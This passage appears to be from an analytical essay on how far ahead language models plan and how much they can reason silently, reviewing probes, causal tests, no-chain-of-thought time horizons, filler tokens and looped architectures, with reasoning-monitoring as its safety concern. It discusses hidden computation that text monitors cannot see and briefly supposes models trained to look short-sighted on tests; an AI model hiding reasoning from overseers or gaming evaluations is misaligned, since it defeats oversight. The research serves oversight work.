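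Practice doesn't seem to fully explain how far ahead models plan. English text contains far more articles than couplets, yet models plan only two words ahead for an article and seven or eight for a rhyme. The distance seems to depend on how far ahead the text constrains a word. An article depends on the word right after it, while a rhyme depends on the word at the end of the next line. Most prose doesn't constrain any particular word eight words ahead. Practice and model size affect whether a model learns to prepare for a constrained word at all. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models first learn the kinds of planning that most reduce their training errors.

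How far people plan also depends on the task, so variation alone isn't a sign that a model's process is alien. But the variation has different causes. In the experiment with sums, people planned less when they had a deadline and could plan a whole sentence when they had time. A model has a fixed number of layers per token, so it can't do more computation before a hard line unless it writes something first.

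### Plans for a story

A plan for what happens next in a story is less specific than a plan for words and can reach further ahead. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. A language model marked the 23,355 main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the world around them. The researchers then tested whether probes could predict the labels of coming events from the hidden state at the end of the latest one.

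Predictions from the hidden states were better than a baseline based on how often each type of event occurs, for at least four events ahead. On average, 344 characters, perhaps 60 words (author's own conversion), separated the end of one event from the start of the next, so four events cover a good deal of a story. But the text itself can hint at later events. A reader who has just seen two characters quarrel, for example, can guess that a reconciliation is coming. Jung and colleagues therefore trained other predictors on the text alone, and the hidden states gave clearly better predictions than these only for the next event.

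Even that advantage doesn't show that the model had planned what would happen, because the hidden states may just be a better summary of the story so far than the text-only predictors had. Steering gave some evidence that the information in those states can affect what the model writes. In OLMo, one of the models, strong steering along the direction the probe had found raised or lowered the share of events between characters, but made the writing somewhat worse. The same method gave no such control over Gemma, whose events the probes had predicted best.

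Sixty words is much further than a clause, but slips of the tongue are no longer the right comparison. The relevant human benchmark would be how far ahead storytellers plan events. Someone telling an anecdote usually knows how it ends before choosing the words of the first sentence, so a reliable advantage for one event ahead is not much by that standard.

### Larger models and later training

Evidence from open models suggests that planning increases with model size, though unevenly. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and even Haiku is now an old model. A newer or larger model might plan whole lines, whereas Qwen-3 plans a phrase.

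Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that reinforcement learning could also encourage planning. When a model training on human text wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it is penalized for that prediction, but the text supplies the correct "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. A model trained by reinforcement learning writes its own text, so after "a" it has to find a noun that fits or produce an error. Failing to plan therefore has worse consequences during reinforcement learning.

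Comparisons between base models and their later versions give mixed results. Maar and colleagues found that versions trained to follow instructions generally rhymed and planned better. Hanna and Ameisen found that base models were slightly better at choosing "an" in the sentences about professions, while later versions were much better at choosing "is" in the subtraction problems. They attribute this to the profession sentences looking like ordinary text and to later training including a lot of mathematics. Neither comparison separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other training after the base model.

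For a larger commercial model, the most relevant work is Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It introduces a method called the Jacobian lens, which finds words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say. For each layer ℓ, the method calculates

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t′ ≥ t.

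The fraction measures how much a small change in the hidden state of token t at layer ℓ alters the final hidden state of that token or a later one, t′. The researchers average this over positions and 1,000 texts, then translate the result into vocabulary. When Sonnet counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the model's later training, the lens also showed reactions such as concern about safety while the model was still reading the user's message. People in conversation likewise begin to prepare a reply before the other person has finished.

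The lens shows that a large model has unspoken words ready for use, but not when it will say them. The formula averages over every later position, so a word that Sonnet will write in three tokens can look the same as one it would write in three hundred, or only if somebody asked. These words are therefore not yet plans in the sense needed to compare models with speakers.

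## Can a model's planning horizon be measured reliably?

A limit on planning would work as a safety standard only if two testers measuring the same model got roughly the same number. Opaque serial depth nearly meets this condition, since anyone who knows a network's architecture and the counting rules can calculate it. But a planning horizon depends on what the network has learned, so testers have to look for it inside the trained model. Published results range from a single token to an entire answer, sometimes for the same model.

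### Reading later tokens from hidden states

The most direct method is to train a probe to predict later tokens from a current hidden state. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with models writing out a chain of thought. Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes a hidden state through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next token. They trained separate probes to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer.

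They tested two models on 12 tasks, from counting digits to general-knowledge questions. One was Qwen3-32B, which used more than 10,000 characters of reasoning per problem. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, and it used about 1,000. They treated the smaller model's foresight as an upper bound for these tasks.

A guess counted as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five. For the task-trained model, accuracy exceeded 50% only for the next two tokens on most tasks. The model is already about to write the first of those, so only the second is evidence of foresight. Accuracy stayed higher for later tokens on two puzzles whose written solutions are repetitive. Qwen3-32B's tokens were much harder to predict on every task.

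The answer probe gave a sharper result on the parity task, in which the model works through a list in writing to determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times. After the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 in the task-trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B.

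On questions about general knowledge and common sense, however, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this a gist, not a plan, because on almost all tasks these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to reply without reasoning. So the horizon that the same probe suggests for the same model ranges from close to zero on one task to the whole chain of thought on another.

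The measured horizon also depends on what counts as success. The probes that Ma and Rui trained on general text did no better than word frequencies eight tokens ahead. That result can be compatible with a two-token horizon if the two were measured against different standards. Suppose a probe's accuracy at one to eight tokens ahead is 75, 55, 45, 38, 32, 28, 25 and 22%, and guessing from word frequencies gets 22% (invented figures). The horizon is two tokens if the probe has to be right more than half the time, and seven if it only has to beat word frequencies.

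### Measuring shared information

A probe's accuracy depends partly on how good the probe is. *Internal Planning in Language Models* tries to avoid this by measuring how much one set of hidden states reveals about another. The researchers first compress each set into one of a limited number of codes. They then count how often each code for the prompt occurs together with each code for a later token, and calculate the mutual information,

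I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where a runs over the codes for the prompt and b over the codes for the later token. The result is zero if the two are independent, and it rises the more one reveals about the other.

In the grammar task, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting value by ten tokens ahead. It stayed high in the path-finding task, in which the model reads a shuffled list of links between points and writes a route from start to goal. On short routes, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

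Each path-finding puzzle had two correct routes and one decoy. On short routes, a model trained in the usual way to predict the next token held 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it didn't take as about the decoy. On longer routes the ratio was 1.45. A single number for the planning horizon measures how far ahead a model looks, so it would leave out how many possible futures the model keeps under consideration.

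The researchers trained these small models separately for each task. They also warn against reading the values as an absolute planning score. They divide each value by the largest in the same experiment, so a model whose shared information falls from 2.0 to 0.4 bits looks the same as one whose information falls from 0.5 to 0.1 bits (invented figures). The raw values aren't an absolute score either, because they can't exceed the logarithm of the number of codes, which the researchers choose. The method can show that a model looks further ahead in one task than in another, but it can't establish that a model stays under a limit.

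### Testing whether a plan has an effect

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a causal test based on a sparse autoencoder, which, like a transcoder, splits a network's internal activity into features. The test has two conditions. First, a later token has to rank near the top when the researchers translate a feature into vocabulary. Second, suppressing that feature has to change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output.

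The researchers applied the test to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as it solved short Python problems. In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which it did by writing "key=lambda x: x[1]" after a comma. Python counts from zero, so 1 means the second element. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma, eight tokens ahead of the "1". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

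Of 60 problems the model could solve, the test labelled 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unlabelled. The labels seem to reflect a real difference between the problems. The base version of the model, before instruction training, solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If the labels were arbitrary, all six failures would fall among the planned problems about once in 78 times (author's own arithmetic).

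The same test found no planning when this model completed the carrot couplet, but Maar and colleagues found planning in all 23 models they tested, including members of the Gemma 2 family. The results differ partly because their test doesn't require finding a feature for the planned word. They also tried steering at every layer and at two positions, and reported the combination that worked best for each pair of rhymes.

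Causal tests can also give different effect sizes at the same point in the same model. When Ma and Rui steered Gemma 3 27B at the line break using an average difference between rhymes, the rhyme changed in 85% to 95% of samples at the best layers. When they copied a hidden state at the line break instead, it changed in 63%.

The 63% is also imprecise, because it comes from five pairs of prompts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. If a standard said that a model stores a plan when the rhyme changes more than half the time, this experiment couldn't show that Gemma met it. Reducing the margin of error from 15 points to 5 would take about 45 pairs, nine times as many (author's arithmetic).

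### Plans that aren't there

A probe would indicate a very long horizon for the model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6. Mutual information avoids this error when the output never varies, because it is then zero. But it also overstates the horizon of a model that counts up in twos from whatever number the prompt gives. If there are 16 equally likely starting numbers, the prompt can share 4 bits with every later token, no matter how distant (author's own example).

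Some tasks contain shortcuts that make a model look as if it is planning ahead. Xu and colleagues could predict the length of the task-trained model's reasoning well in the parity task, because a longer list of digits takes longer to count. Their predictions were poor in another puzzle, where the model had to work out whether two points lie on the same loop and the length of its reasoning depended on the route between them. A tester who tried only the parity task might conclude that the model had planned its whole solution before it began.

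A search through thousands of features will also turn up some that match a plan by accident. Shirsath (2025), in *Can Transformers Plan in a Single Forward Pass?*, asked Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters for three reasons to teach logic in kindergarten, from least to most compelling. Shirsath searched about 16,000 features for ones that were active in the introduction and the third reason but not in the first two, and found 30. Most of them responded to related words in both places, such as "kindergarten" and "playful". One looked like a real plan. It responded to words about love and was active before the model had written any of the reasons, and the third reason mentioned "a love of learning". But it also responded to unrelated topics, and it stopped firing when Shirsath changed the prompt more heavily. If one feature in a thousand fits such a pattern by chance, a search of 16,000 will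 find about 16 of them (author's own arithmetic).

Causal tests can produce false alarms too. Another Python problem in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* asks for the n-th tetrahedral number, and the correct formula contains "(n+2)". The researchers traced a plan for that "2" to a feature at the word "find" in the prompt, 162 tokens before the formula began. Suppressing the feature made the model write a different, incorrect solution. But if the instruction was worded in the obvious way ("find the n-th tetrahedral number"), the model had not yet read which number to find, so it couldn't have been planning the formula. More likely, the feature also does some other job, and suppressing it disrupted the answer. The researchers report that some features passed both conditions even though nine of the ten words they promoted had nothing to do with the task.

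The strength of an intervention also matters. In several cases, strong suppression made the model produce nonsense, such as a long run of "the". The planned token disappears from nonsense too, so the researchers left these cases unlabelled. They suggested that thresholds for repetition and improbability could sort such cases automatically, but had not yet set any.

### Plans that the tools miss

Feature tests can detect a plan only if their features represent it. In the sentences about dogs and subtraction, Hanna and Ameisen found planning features more often for the answers 1, 2 and 3 than for larger numbers. They couldn't tell whether the models lacked a representation of larger numbers or the transcoder had failed to capture it. Their method for tracing connections between features also holds the model's attention fixed, so it can't detect a plan that works by changing which earlier tokens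 the model attends to. They found such a mechanism in couplets but had to confirm it with separate experiments.

Testing one component at a time can miss a plan that is spread over several. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui replaced the outputs of single attention heads at the line break and found no measurable effect. When they replaced the outputs of five heads at once, the rhyme changed in 46% of samples, or 57% in a more precise version of the experiment.

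Testing whether a model has planned a particular word can miss a plan that specifies only the meaning. Suppose a model writing a letter has planned from early on to refuse a refund. It might later write "unfortunately", "we regret" or "we are unable", depending on which token is sampled. A probe for the exact word would often be wrong, even though the model had planned the refusal long before.

The two-condition test also misses plans that do not yet affect the model's output, because it requires a plan to affect the very next token. Testing every feature of Gemma 2 2B at every layer and token would take more than 40 million checks for a text of 100 tokens (author's own arithmetic), so the researchers keep only the 20,000 to 30,000 features that help to predict the next token. If a model had already chosen the ending of a story but was still describing the weather, the test would miss that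 plan.

Few open tools exist for studying larger models. Hanna and Ameisen had transcoders for Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, so they could study the 32-billion-parameter version only with probes and by observing its behaviour. Maar and colleagues say training the kind of transcoder Anthropic used takes days on an expensive processor, even for one modestly sized model.

When a rule sets a maximum horizon, missed plans are the more dangerous error, because the tester would approve a model that plans further than allowed. A developer who wants to pass also has a reason to prefer weak tools. Any standard therefore needs evidence that its test can detect a plan. Testers could get this evidence by training a model to plan a known distance ahead and checking that the test finds the plan.

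### What a standard would have to specify

A standard measure of planning horizon needs a common unit. Token counts differ between models because Gemma treats a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama treat them as one. Counting in words or characters would remove this difference. The measure also needs a defined starting point. In the sorting problem, the feature for "1" was first active 11 tokens before the "1", but the first token it changed was the comma, 8 tokens before the "1". Either distance could reasonably be called the planning horizon.

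Some of the tasks have to reward planning much further ahead than the end of a couplet, because a model may not plan that far unless it needs to. Some would also have to stay secret, or developers could train their models to look short-sighted on them.

A causal test has to specify where to intervene, how strongly, and what to compare the result with. Ma and Rui used two useful controls, replacing the hidden state with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence, and neither produced the new rhyme often. Judging whether earlier words have changed to suit the planned one is harder to standardise. Hanna and Ameisen did this by hand for 100 outputs per model, after finding a language model's judgements unreliable. Two testers could easily disagree about whether "a small, curious" prepares the reader for a fox. A standard would need several raters and a published figure for how often they agree.

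The threshold must then specify how often a plan has to appear and how certain the tester has to be. A model that plans eight words ahead in 5% of its outputs has a horizon of eight under one threshold and zero under another. Rare long plans may matter more for safety than typical ones, so a report should give the full distribution of planning lengths, not just the average.

If the standard requires a humanlike horizon, people have to do the same tasks as models. The existing estimates for people come from ordinary speech, not from writing couplets or Python. Researchers can't suppress a feature in a person's brain as they can in a model, so the comparison would need a test that works on both. For example, testers could change the required rhyme after the third word of a line and measure how often people and models still finish the line well. This would show how early each commits to an ending,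 though it wouldn't measure hidden plans directly.

Finally, testers need access to the model. If the model is closed, the developer would have to give outside testers the weights or run the interventions for them under supervision. For a behavioural test like the one with the changed rhyme, testers only need to edit the model's unfinished text, but some companies don't allow that either.

### A report card for one model

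The table shows what a tester might report. Model X and all its figures are invented, but researchers have used these methods.

| Task | Method | Horizon of Model X | People on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Probe is right more than half the time | 1 word | Not measured |
| Written reasoning | Probe beats word frequencies | 5 words | Not measured |
| Couplets | Probe at the line break | 8 words | Not measured |
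| Couplets | Copying the hidden state at the line break | 0 words | Not measured |
| Couplets | Steering at the rhyme word | 8 words | Not measured |
| Python problems | Suppressing features | 6 words in a fifth of problems, no verdict in three-fifths | Not measured |

A measured planning horizon depends on the task and the method as well as the model. If a rule allowed a horizon of at most five words, Model X would pass or fail depending on which row the tester used, even though none of the measurements is wrong. Averaging the rows wouldn't help, because the average would depend on how many couplets the tester had included. In the couplets, Model X resembles the largest Qwen and Llama models, where a tester can read the rhyme at the line break but the model relies on the rhyme word itself.

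Current methods do better on narrower questions, such as whether an open model stores a certain kind of plan at a certain place. Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui, working separately, both found that Gemma 3 27B uses rhyme information stored at the line break and that Qwen3-32B makes little or no use of it. A developer could use a fixed set of such tests to check whether a new version of a model plans differently from the last one.

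Finding a single limit that holds for all tasks will take much longer. Researchers could settle the unit, the controls and the number of prompts fairly quickly, since these require agreement and money. Establishing a human baseline and detecting plans for meanings require new experiments, and access to closed models depends on the companies that own them. Until then, a short measured horizon for a leading commercial model could mean either that the model doesn't plan far ahead or that the test couldn't detect its plans.

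## How much can models work out without writing anything down?

Even a perfect measure of word planning would miss much of what a model does in its hidden states. Suppose a model reads a math competition problem and immediately replies "84". It has planned no further than the next token, yet it may have solved a problem that takes a person half an hour. This isn't latent planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it, because the model needn't represent any later word.

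Silent problem solving matters more for hidden capability than planning ahead does, because someone who monitors the model's text sees the answer "84" but none of the working. A model may be able to do a great deal of silent work even if it never plans past the next word, and preparing rhymes a line ahead doesn't mean it can do any hard work silently.

### Timing silent work against people

Researchers express silent ability as a no-chain-of-thought time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time without writing out its reasoning. They collect tasks with known or estimated human times, make the model answer at once, and fit a curve to its successes:

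p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, applies this method to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It uses 37 benchmarks from an existing suite called Think Fast. In 31 of them, the answer is a single token, so the model can't write out any reasoning. The other six require longer answers, such as programs, and the model may be able to do some of its reasoning as it writes them.

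The suite was too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and the curve for the single-token tasks put its horizon at 2.5 hours, with a 95% interval that started at 13 minutes and had no useful upper bound. The testers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The testers guess that the horizon is 15 to 40 minutes.

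A reader objected that the imaginary failures largely determine the answer. Adding a single imaginary benchmark of 32-hour tasks gives a horizon of 1.6 hours, while adding twenty that start at one hour gives 13 minutes. Based on the real results, the reader would not have been surprised if Astra solved 60% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and would conclude only that its horizon, if it has one, is probably above 8 minutes. One of the testers said it was reasonable to assume the failures because Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, but admitted that the assumption was "not super principled".

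The reader has the stronger argument, because the original curve is nearly flat and so can't support a precise horizon. Its k is about 0.28, so Astra solves 80% of one-minute tasks and still solves half of those that take 2.5 hours. If its odds of success were a fifth lower on every task, the horizon would fall from 2.5 hours to about 67 minutes (author's own arithmetic).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra only on competition mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a result of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. AISI had limited time for testing and warned that the figure may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data.

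| Model and tasks | Horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Think Fast | 3.0 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition mathematics (AISI) | 3.6 minutes |
| Astra, Think Fast without the benchmarks where its performance hardly varied | 9.2 minutes |
| Astra, Think Fast with ten imaginary benchmarks | 19 minutes |
| Astra, competition mathematics (AISI) | 30.9 minutes |
| Astra, Think Fast as it stands | 2.5 hours |

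GPT-5.5's horizon is also uncertain, with an interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes, so these figures alone don't prove that Astra is better. The scores on individual benchmarks are stronger evidence. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. Accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

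Astra's silent horizon also varies greatly between tasks. It was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics, 90 seconds on sudoku and 15 seconds on KenKen, another number puzzle. Any overall figure therefore depends on the mix of tasks, as an average planning horizon does. It also depends on the success rate the tester requires. With the imaginary benchmarks included, the horizon for 80% success is only a minute and a half.

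### Chains of facts

The forum author Subramani, who tested Astra separately, recalls that earlier models had horizons of two to three minutes and that horizons had doubled about once a year. At that rate, the rise AISI measured would take about three years (author's own arithmetic). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* was written by testers who had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

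The jump was so large that Subramani at first suspected OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems (*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*). To rule this out, Subramani wrote 24 new prompts that require a model to chain several facts together. Finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, takes two such steps, or hops. Subramani told Astra and Sol to give the answer as their first token, and ran each prompt at least 20 times on each model. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 samples from each model.

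One group of questions shows the limit of Astra's ability. Given a city, the model has to identify the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani made the questions harder by describing the city less and less directly.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
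| The national capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Adding a well-known fact, Einstein's birthplace, to the chain cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%, a larger drop than chance is likely to produce in samples of this size (author's own calculation). So the length of the chain seems to matter as well as the obscurity of the facts. By Subramani's rough summary, Astra manages four or five hops when at least one fact is fairly rare, and Sol manages two or three. Astra still missed questions that Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

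These questions make it unlikely that contamination explains the whole improvement. But they don't confirm AISI's figure of 30.9 minutes, because Astra could have both become much better at silent reasoning and seen some of the competition problems.

Models that can answer each half of a two-hop question often fail the whole question when they don't write out the steps, according to earlier research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). In some of these failures, the model retrieves the linking fact, such as Texas, but its higher layers don't use it. Timing may be part of the reason. If "Texas" becomes available only after the layers that store facts about Texas, the model can't use it to look up those facts.

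In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested models on two-hop questions about artificial facts. Each question required combining two facts through a linking entity that had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer and two looped ones answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then built looped networks that turn the linking entity back into a token's input representation before the second loop. Two of the three versions answered nearly all the questions when trained to predict only the answers. When such networks were trained to predict every token, as language models are, accuracy rose and then fell, although the networks still remembered both facts.

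Astra's results don't contradict this. Belgrade and the Danube presumably appear in many chains of facts in Astra's training data, so Subramani's questions combine familiar links in new ways. A model may be good at chaining facts about widely discussed places but bad at chaining facts from a company's internal records.

### Does the number of layers predict silent ability?

If a model reasoning without writing has to work through its layers in order, a deeper network might manage more steps. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how many steps models can learn to take without writing anything down. Their task uses a map on which several equally long paths lead out from a centre. The model is given the end point of one path and has to name the first point after the centre on that path. All the paths look alike near the centre, so the model can do better than guessing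 only by tracing the path between the centre and the end point.

An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on this task learned to trace paths of up to three steps, and adding layers didn't help. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after extra training, and GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven. These numbers are generous, because a model only had to do detectably better than chance to pass at a given length. Models trained to write out the steps solved 20-step problems after only 20 weight updates.

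The limit seems to come mainly from what models learn in training. Models trained on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems could then solve some eight-step problems. The researchers also cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on short and long problems together could work through at least 15 steps without writing them down. They think their results give some support to monitoring written reasoning, if similar limits hold for other tasks. But a limit that better training problems can raise is less secure than one set by the architecture, and the study appeared five months before Astra.

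The forum user who described the looped design that overwrites its stored states also ran a test of Astra that bears more directly on depth. The user generated long lists of small calculations, such as "a = 8, b = 3, b = b + a, a = b − 2", and asked for the final value of one variable (here a is 9). Subramani's instructions prevented written reasoning, and the user checked that every model had used no reasoning tokens. The user then measured how many calculations each model could follow before its success rate fell to half. Astra managed roughly four times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4, although OpenAI says that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The user concluded that depth is a poor guide to how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing anything down.

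This is one person's test, and it covers only OpenAI's models. The user later found that Astra could sometimes predict the result without following every step. For example, dividing two small numbers and rounding down often gives 0 or 1, regardless of the earlier steps. So the user wrote two new versions, one that only swaps values and one that uses addition, subtraction and XOR, a bit-by-bit comparison. Every model did worse on these, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as the others.

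Even the new versions may not force a model to work step by step. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 64 swaps take six rounds (author's own arithmetic). Part of Astra's lead could come from learning more efficient methods of this kind.

One reader of the post agreed that the jump was striking but noted that OpenAI's public statements are evidence against the design the user suspected. Another commented that Astra could follow many more steps here than in Subramani's questions because the lists give each calculation in the order the model needs it, so the model can start work as it reads. In Subramani's question, the clue that starts the chain, Einstein's birth city, comes at the end.

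The user's conclusion holds against using depth to predict how much sequential thinking a model can do without putting it into words. Sheffield and colleagues offer their measure as a proxy for this ability, and one model can evidently score several times higher than another of similar depth. Depth could still set an upper limit, since GPT-4 may have used little of what its layers allowed. But developers can't infer from an unchanged depth that a new model's silent ability is unchanged, so they have to test it.

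Those tests also have to control what comes before the answer, because even irrelevant text there can raise accuracy. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Ryan Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when he inserted irrelevant text such as "1 2 3" before the answer. Repeating the problem had a similar effect. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that some frontier models answer more accurately after meaningless filler text. Counting to 500 before answering raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%.

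Filler text lets a standard transformer do more computation in parallel, but it adds no layers for a longer sequence of steps. The extra computation may not fully explain why filler helps, because the added text can also change how a model approaches the question. Either way, a model's silent horizon, meaning how much it can work out without writing anything down, depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a test without filler can understate it.

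### Silent thought in people

People can think about a problem for hours without speaking or writing, return to it the next day, and spend longer on it if it turns out to be hard. A standard transformer can spend more sequential steps on a hard problem only by writing something. Building it with more layers is a crude remedy because the network then runs the extra layers on easy and hard problems alike, as Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, points out.

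Models may be better or worse than people at solving problems, though, depending on the task. Without writing out any steps, Astra got 77% of the competition problems right, and even the small GPT-2 learned to multiply nine-digit numbers, which very few people can do in their heads. But Astra solved only 15% of the KenKen puzzles, and it often fails to follow a chain of facts that a well-informed person could work through in a minute or two.

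A 30-minute time horizon describes the difficulty of the problems a model can solve. It doesn't show that the model has done half an hour of human thinking in one step, because a person's half hour may include false starts, checking, and recalling a theorem that a model can retrieve within a few layers. People also normally solve competition problems on paper, so we can't tell from the time horizon whether people or models are better at thinking silently. For a fair comparison, people would have to solve the same problems without writing anything down.

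It is also unclear which part of a model corresponds to silent human thought. People often think in words, as when they rehearse an argument before a meeting. The nearest equivalent in a model may be its chain of thought, which is also in words and can run as long as the problem requires. However, other people can read a model's chain of thought.

The phrase "humanlike horizon" is therefore ambiguous. Suppose two models both prepare their words about a clause ahead, as human speakers do. Without writing anything down, one can solve only problems that take a person ten seconds, while the other can solve problems that take an hour. The second could do far more that a reader of its text would never see, even though both plan their speech like people.

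Giving a model as much silent thought as a human wouldn't help either. People can reason privately for hours, and the visible-reasoning argument would fail for a model that could do the same. Even Conjecture, which wants systems to reason as people do, wants them to show their work. A developer who wants to oversee a model by reading its text should aim for much less silent thought than a person can do, however far ahead the model plans its words.

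## Can developers keep the horizon short?

Before training a network, developers decide how many layers it has and what it can pass from one token to the next, so they can limit how much it could work out between readable tokens. They can't set how far ahead it prepares its words in the same way, because the network learns that during training. A developer who wants to limit both needs a separate method for each.

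### Running the same layers again

The most direct way to limit depth is to cap the number of layers and run each layer once per token. Looped transformers make such a cap harder to define. A typical one has a few opening layers that turn text into hidden states, a middle block that runs r times, and a few closing layers that produce the probabilities for the next token. With P opening layers, M middle layers and C closing layers, each token passes through

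P + r × M + C

layers, although the computer stores only P + M + C. If these numbers are 4, 24 and 4, two loops give 56 layers and eight loops give 200, all from the weights of a 32-layer network (author's own arithmetic).

Repeating a model's layers mainly saves memory. Nanbeige 4.2, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, runs its 22 layers twice for each token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, explains that it needs no more storage than a 22-layer model but almost twice the computation. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but names no study. Repeating layers can't in itself reduce computation, though a looped model might use less than a much larger standard model of equal ability.

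So far, a few loops seem to be enough. Nanbeige's developers found that going beyond two passes barely helped and made training much slower. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle blocks three times per token. A survey in the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* lists four loops for Ouro and two for Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model. (An AI model wrote the survey, and the post's author had not read most of the papers.) If so few loops remain the most efficient choice, developers would lose little under a cap of four.

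A developer can change the number of loops, r, in a finished looped model, though, whereas an ordinary transformer keeps the layers it was trained with. Huginn, a 2025 research model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained with about 32 loops on average and could make use of 64 afterwards. Other looped models get worse beyond the number they trained with. A useful cap would therefore apply to the largest number of loops at which the model still works well. Anyone can test this on an open model, but outsiders can't change the number of loops in a closed one without the company's help.

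It is also unclear how low the cap has to be. The researcher Fabien Roger once proposed counting a system as relying mainly on text if it never runs more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through readable words. He put GPT-3 at about 400 serial operations per token, so a model could run 250 times as many per token and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, asked experts on circuit complexity about limits of this kind. They told him that a depth limit gives much assurance only if it is very low, and he calls a limit in the hundreds, apparently meaning layers, "a fake bound".

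Developers could monitor the loops directly instead of limiting them. *When Depth Adds Nothing* tests this on a looped model with only 2.3 million parameters, trained with reinforcement learning on a task whose input sometimes leaked the reward. Probes at every loop perfectly separated the cases with a leak from those without, but so did probes on the model before reinforcement training and probes on the input alone. The probes detected the leak in the input but did not show what the model did with it.

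### Feeding hidden states back

A standard looped model still has to write a token before it can carry its final result back to the first layer. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) remove this restriction in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. They point out that a written token can carry very little information. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, each token carries at most 18 bits, while a hidden state of 5,120 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 81,920 bits (author's own arithmetic).

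A standard transformer discards its top hidden state once it has chosen a token. A full-bandwidth transformer combines that state with the chosen token to make the next input:

input(t) = [W₁ h(t−1)] ⊙ σ(W₂ e(t)).

Here h(t−1) is the top hidden state from the previous step, e(t) is the list of numbers that represents the newly written token, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through.

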